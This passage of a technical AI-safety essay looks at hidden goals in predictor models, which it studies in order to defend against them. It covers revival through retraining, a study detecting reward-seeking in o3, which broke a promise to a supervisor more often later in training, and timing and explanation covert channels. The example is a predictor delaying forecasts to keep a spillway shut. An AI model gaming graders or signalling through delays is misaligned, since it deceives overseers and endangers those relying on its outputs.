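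It is less clear whether ordinary updates would revive something suppressed, because most of these experiments retrain a model on exactly what its makers had tried to remove. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that examples with a sentence structure similar to the suppressed text brought it back more readily than examples about the same topic. In one case, topical data restored nothing after many steps, while data with a similar form restored the forgotten keywords after a few, so screening the new data by topic would have missed the risk.

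*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that networks edited to suppress a secret produced it again after one to three training steps on the secret itself. Those steps also teach the secret, so this is weak evidence on its own that the secret had remained in the network, but a probe could still read it from the edited network's activity. When the researchers instead trained that network on background text that didn't contain the secret, the secret stayed suppressed for all fifty steps. Its probability never rose above 0.0026, compared with at most 0.016 in a randomly initialised network. Information can therefore remain in a network through at least some further training without affecting its output. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned data with little effect alone can change a model's behaviour when combined with clean data.

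Knowledge of Korean also differs from a goal in whether training rewards it. Training on Korean text rewards a model for using Korean, so it is likely to bring back a hidden ability to do so. Training on honest data about pumps and floods doesn't reward the goal of a full reservoir. That goal might still affect the answers by accident, as h did in network B, but we can't infer from the unlearning results how often this would happen. Those results mainly show what could happen if somebody trained a predictor on data that favoured the goal.

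### New beliefs that separate motives

Some goals might become visible in a system's behavior if the system came to believe something new. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this idea to study models that try to please whatever grades them. A model that does what its users want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave alike when users want what the grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore used further training to convince models that the two now differed.

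The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents described what graders and users like, but never how a model behaves, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how far their style followed the grader.

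The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference at a time, and models often assumed that the party they cared about shared it. A model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style might adopt that style to please users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target. For example, when the grader was compared with the users, changing the documents shifted the grader-pleasing model's coding style by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. But the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the unmodified model already leaned that way.

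They then studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. This run had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task by breaking the promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Broken promises when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
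|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Fine-tuning can create a tendency as well as reveal one, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that it may have side effects. Comparing the two versions reduces this worry. Both received the same kinds of documents, so the documents alone can't explain why the late version responded so much more strongly. If the late version were just better at absorbing new claims, its response to conflicts that didn't involve the grader should also have grown, but on the coding-style tests that response changed comparatively little.

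Training a model to cheat on programming tests also made it more sensitive to the grader. The average shift in coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The evidence that this sensitivity grows during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The models also didn't always recall the planted beliefs when a task made those beliefs relevant.

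The method could help distinguish some predictors that give the same answers. Suppose the waterworks gives two predictors documents that falsely describe a new grader, which awards q when an event happens and 1 − q when it doesn't. An honest predictor would change its answers to questions about graders, but it would still give the pump a 0.7 chance of a fault. A predictor that chose its answers to score well with its grader would raise that to 1, which has the highest expected score under the new rule.

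The test works only for goals that depend on the planted belief. Predictor 3 has the log score written into its program, so it would keep answering 0.7 whatever it learned about graders. Predictor 2's ranking isn't connected to its answers, so a new belief about the reservoir couldn't make the ranking affect them unless the fine-tuning also built a connection. Reward-seeking in o3 already affected its behavior, so these results aren't evidence that an unused goal can become active.

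To test this directly, researchers could take two predictors that give identical answers, only one of which contains an unused goal. They would train both on the same new data and count the steps each needed before its answers began to favour the goal. For the positive inputs in the toy example, B needed one step and A needed 44, but that gap comes from the large value chosen for h(1). Lee and colleagues' experiment has almost the right form, but it tests an ability rather than a goal. If both predictors needed about the same amount of training, the unused goal would add little risk, since the same data could give a goal to any predictor.

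### Freezing the weights or starting again

If nobody changes a predictor's weights after training, gradient descent can't connect an idle branch to its answers. Networks A and B would keep returning x forever. Freezing the weights removes every risk in this section that comes from later training, including relearning and subliminal transfer, but it doesn't correct wrong answers the predictor already gives.

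The drawback is that the predictor's built-in knowledge goes out of date. Scientist AI's posterior depends on a fixed dataset, so adding data changes the training target. Instead of retraining, engineers could put recent facts into the query, for example by asking for the chance of a flood given that an inspector found a crack this morning. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the query, even though they hadn't learned it in training. They saw this as a weakness, but it also means that a network can make some use of new facts without changing its weights. Queries have a maximum length, so this can't replace retraining indefinitely.

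Freezing also works only while the owner controls every copy. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify them. A predictor with an unused goal could be harmless at the waterworks and still make it easier for someone else to build a system that pursues the goal.

To retrain the predictor from scratch, engineers add the new observations to the old data, choose fresh random weights and run the whole training process again. Because this discards the old weights, it does not carry over an idle branch from the old network. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues found good evidence for this by suppressing an ability in one model and training a network with fresh random weights to copy that model's outputs. The new network kept the visible behaviour, but it relearned the suppressed ability much more slowly than the model it had copied.

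But training a new network from scratch doesn't remove the causes of a goal. The models that O'Brien and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues trained from scratch lacked certain knowledge because researchers had removed the relevant text. If something in the waterworks' data or training method tends to produce a ranking of futures, a second run might well produce such a ranking too. And if engineers train the new network to copy the old one's answers, it will also copy any wrong answers that a goal caused.

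Lee and colleagues tested a method that takes less computation than full retraining. They shrank a network's existing weights, added random noise, and then trained the damaged network to recover its earlier outputs. More damage generally made the hidden ability harder to restore, but the repair also took longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired network resisted relearning about as well as one trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and the method used 60–80% as much computation. An engineer could apply it without knowing where in the network a goal might be, although Lee and colleagues tested it only on knowledge and skills.

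## Time, computation and other outputs besides the answer

Besides returning a number, a predictor with frozen weights takes time, uses electricity and memory, and may print an explanation. If people or machines react to any of these, a goal that changes no answer could still affect the world through them.

### What a running predictor puts out

The formal safety case by Bengio and colleagues covers only answers, so it leaves out response time and electricity. Suppose Predictor 1 answers the pump query in 40 milliseconds, while Predictor 2, which also ranks a thousand futures, takes 55. Both return 0.7, so the formal case treats them as the same Predictor.

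In a neural network, the delay may disappear. A standard network of fixed size does the same number of multiplications for every query, whatever its weights are. If the ranking occupies units that would otherwise be idle, it takes no extra time. A delay appears only if the program can run longer on some queries than on others.

Scientist AI has a slower mode, which averages the Predictor's answers over several randomly sampled sets of statements from the Explainer. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of a pump fault at 0.9 given half of the possible explanations and at 0.5 given the other half. The average over all of them is 0.7, but an average over 16 random explanations is typically off by 0.2/√16 = 0.05, so the same query might return 0.65 on one run and 0.75 on the next. The formal definition gives each query a single number, so it doesn't capture this variation. A program that could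 choose its own random numbers could err low when that served a goal and high when it didn't matter, and its answers would still average 0.7.

The system can also return an explanation trace containing the statements behind an answer. Several explanations may support the same number equally well, and choosing one of eight can convey three bits of information. The wording can also affect how the number comes across, since a 20% chance of losing water pressure may sound worse next to a paragraph about a leaking main than next to one about last week's repairs. The guardrail's formula estimates the effect of releasing the number but not the effect of releasing the explanation.

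### Confinement and noninterference

Computer security has precise definitions for this kind of problem. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it passes nothing to its owner. Unlike a wrong result, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence. The program could write the data to a file, encode them in its bill, or vary how heavily it loads the computer, which another program could detect as a slowdown. Lampson used the term *covert channel* for routes like the last one, which aren't meant to carry information at all. He argued that if the program has any effect on the system, however small, a suitable code can use it to send a message, though perhaps very slowly.

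If Predictor 2's ranking always takes 15 milliseconds, it slows other programs on the machine by the same amount whichever futures it favours. The slowdown might reveal that something extra is running, but not which futures the ranking favours. If the delay depends on which futures it favours, the ranking is no longer confined.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical test called *noninterference*. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and let P(w) be the same sequence without the commands of a group G. Group G doesn't interfere with user u if, for every w,

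what u sees after w = what u sees after P(w).

In the waterworks case, the steps of the ranking correspond to G's commands, and the engineer who reads the answers corresponds to u. The test is then the deletion reading of "changes no answer". Predictor 2 passes it, but Predictor 3 fails it for its score.

Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function contains everything the system shows its users. They mention that users may learn things in other ways, but leave those out of the model. If the engineer's screen also shows the processing time, deleting the ranking changes the displayed time from 55 to 40, and Predictor 2 fails the test. The survey *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (2022) cites a similar general result, that a system that satisfies noninterference can violate it once the model includes timing.

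*Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* (Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf, 2011) distinguishes versions of noninterference that ignore time, count program steps or use clock time. Its test changes a secret value instead of deleting commands. Two branches of a program with the same number of steps can still take different amounts of time, for example because one needs data from slower memory.

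For Predictor 2, the secret value could be the direction of the ranking. Suppose the thousand futures arrive already ordered from fullest to emptiest reservoir, and the program sorts them by insertion, moving each one back until it is in place. Putting the fullest first takes 999 comparisons, and putting the emptiest first takes 499,500. The response time would reveal which order the program uses. A sorting method that always makes the same number of comparisons avoids this, at least in the step count.

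| What counts as output | Deleting the ranking | Reversing the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | no change | no change |
| The answer and the number of steps | fewer steps | a large change with insertion sorting, none with a fixed number of steps |
| The answer and the clock time | usually a faster answer | perhaps a small change even with a fixed number of steps |

Stricter definitions count every message as output. *Towards Language-Based Mitigation of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2021) requires that an observer learn nothing about the secret from seeing when each packet leaves. A program violates this if it sends one packet for one value of the secret and two for another, whatever the packets contain.

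### Measurements on language models

Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece. *Mirage* (2026) describes two delays that a user can observe: the wait for the first piece, which mostly reflects queueing and prompt processing, and the gaps between later pieces. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of the packets. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reviews why the timing can depend on the content. For example, some services have a small model draft several words for a large model to check, and the answer arrives faster when the large model accepts more of them.

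In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much encrypted traffic reveals about the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 language models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 wordings with 100 repetitions each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the traffic and tested them on wordings not used in training. Classifiers scored higher if they caught the topic with few false alarms, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. With timing alone, the average score was about 70%.

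Most of this information came from packet sizes, which largely reflect the lengths of the words in the answer. A predictor that returns every probability in the same format wouldn't leak information this way, so the timing result is more relevant here.

Traffic can also reveal which system is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to ten models, 100 times each. Their classifier used packet sizes, directions and timing to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy, where guessing would get 10%. It identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy. They also recorded traffic from teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. All the agents used the same model, so the differences in traffic came from the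 work.

These classifiers had labelled recordings of every model, category or task they might have to name. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that identifying agents from traffic requires a recording point on the network and trained classifiers for each agent and provider, and yields only a probable answer. To find a hidden ranking this way, an engineer would need recordings of predictors known to contain one. The models in these experiments also gave different answers, so the results aren't direct evidence that timing can distinguish two predictors that give the same answer to every query.

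### Costing, leaking and pursuing

A worry about a goal's side effects might be that the goal uses resources, that it leaves a trace an observer could read, or that such a trace is a means of pursuing something. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

A goal almost certainly uses some resources, since storing or computing anything takes memory or energy. But the amount can be tiny, and it may not show up as a difference between two networks of the same size. Any other computation that changes no answer could use just as much.

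Whether an observer could read the trace depends on the noise. Suppose network delays vary by about 100 milliseconds, and the engineer knows that Predictor 1 takes 40 milliseconds on average. If she times 400 answers from Predictor 2, the uncertainty of the average is 100/√400 = 5 milliseconds, so Predictor 2's extra 15 milliseconds would stand out. The experiments on language models are good evidence that topics, tasks and the identity of a model leave readable traces, but they didn't test for goals. Even from a clear delay, the engineer would learn only that the program does something extra.

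Saying that a program pursues something through the trace is a much stronger claim. Suppose the waterworks' controller keeps the spillway shut whenever no forecast arrives within two seconds. On a dry day, opening it would be safe, and the honest probability of a flood is 0.02. A program with the goal of a full reservoir could compute 0.02, wait three seconds and then return it. The goal is unused because the answer is still the honest one, but the delay keeps the spillway shut and the reservoir full.

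A program can use delay to pursue a goal only if it can vary the delay to suit the goal and the receiver's reaction serves the goal. Predictor 2 can't vary its delay in this way. If its ranking always took three seconds, the spillway would also stay shut, but the same would happen if the ranking were reversed to favour an empty reservoir. The delay would therefore be a harmful side effect of the ranking, not a way of achieving its goal. The second condition would fail if the controller waited for every forecast, however late, because the three-second delay would then have no effect on the spillway.

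Lampson's argument shows that someone could write a program that signals through its timing. The traffic measurements don't show that a trained model does so, because timing can vary as a by-product of ordinary processing. Training that scores only the answers doesn't reward a well-timed delay, and a network that does a fixed number of operations has no way to delay its answer deliberately. The risk is greater for a system that controls how long it reasons and which explanation it shows. It would make sense to extend consequence-invariant training explicitly to the effects of delays and explanations.

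### Fixed budgets, padding and stateless operation

A *fixed computation budget* gives every query the same number of steps, so the step count no longer depends on the query or on any goal. But it wastes computation on easy queries. If 90% of queries need 0.1 seconds and the rest need 2 seconds, the average is 0.29 seconds, so giving every query 2 seconds takes about seven times as much computation. With a smaller budget, the hard queries get worse answers.

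A generous time limit also allows a ranking to run unnoticed. Under a tight limit, the ranking uses time needed for the answer. If it used a quarter of the time needed to average 16 explanations, there would be time for only 12, and the typical error would rise from 0.05 to 0.058. Training for accuracy would then favor removing the ranking.

*Padding* the response time means holding each answer until a set moment. If the scaffold releases every forecast 1.5 seconds after the query, the program can't use small delays to signal to the people who receive the answers. Every answer then takes as long as the slowest permitted query, and the scaffold needs a rule for answers that aren't ready. If it withholds them, a program can still keep the spillway shut by running late, so padding works best with a fixed budget. Padding also doesn't hide electricity use or the load on the machine. A 1975 comment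 by Lipner on Lampson's paper, summarised in lecture notes from Purdue University, proposed giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. It wasn't clear that this could work, because users also have a sense of time outside the system.

Adding random noise takes less overhead than making everything uniform, but it protects less. McDonald and Bar Or tried three partial defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that was unusually hard to protect. Random padding of packet sizes lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending five word-pieces at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding dummy packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. A predictor that returns one number is easier to protect, because making every answer the same size adds almost no overhead.

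Explanations are harder to make uniform without making them useless to auditors. Under Lampson's principle of *masking*, the caller determines everything a program feeds into its side channels. This suggests a partial solution, in which the scaffold supplies the random numbers and fixes how many explanations the system samples. Auditors could then rerun any query and get the same answer and explanation, so the system couldn't pass off a deliberate choice as chance. The system could still have a built-in preference for certain wordings.

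*Stateless operation* means that the program keeps nothing from one query to the next. Lampson required this of any confined program, and it also holds for the Predictor in Scientist AI. A stateless program can't collect information over a month and act on it later, or keep count of which delays worked. But people have to supply the relevant background again with every query.

The service around a stateless model may still have a memory. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used response times to detect whether services stored work from earlier prompts to answer similar ones faster. It found that 8 of 17 providers did this, and 7 of those shared the stored work between customers. Turning this storage off makes repeated queries slower and more expensive. *Mirage* proposes isolation as a provable defence. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to reintroduce memory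 openly, by including earlier queries in the context for a harm check. Statelessness wouldn't stop the delay on the dry day, because that delay depends only on the current query.

Where full enforcement is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting how much information can leak. If the scaffold releases answers at only four possible moments, the choice of moment carries at most two bits per query. That would greatly slow the leak of a long document. It would do little to protect the waterworks if one of the four moments came after the controller's deadline, because a single late forecast is enough to keep the spillway shut.
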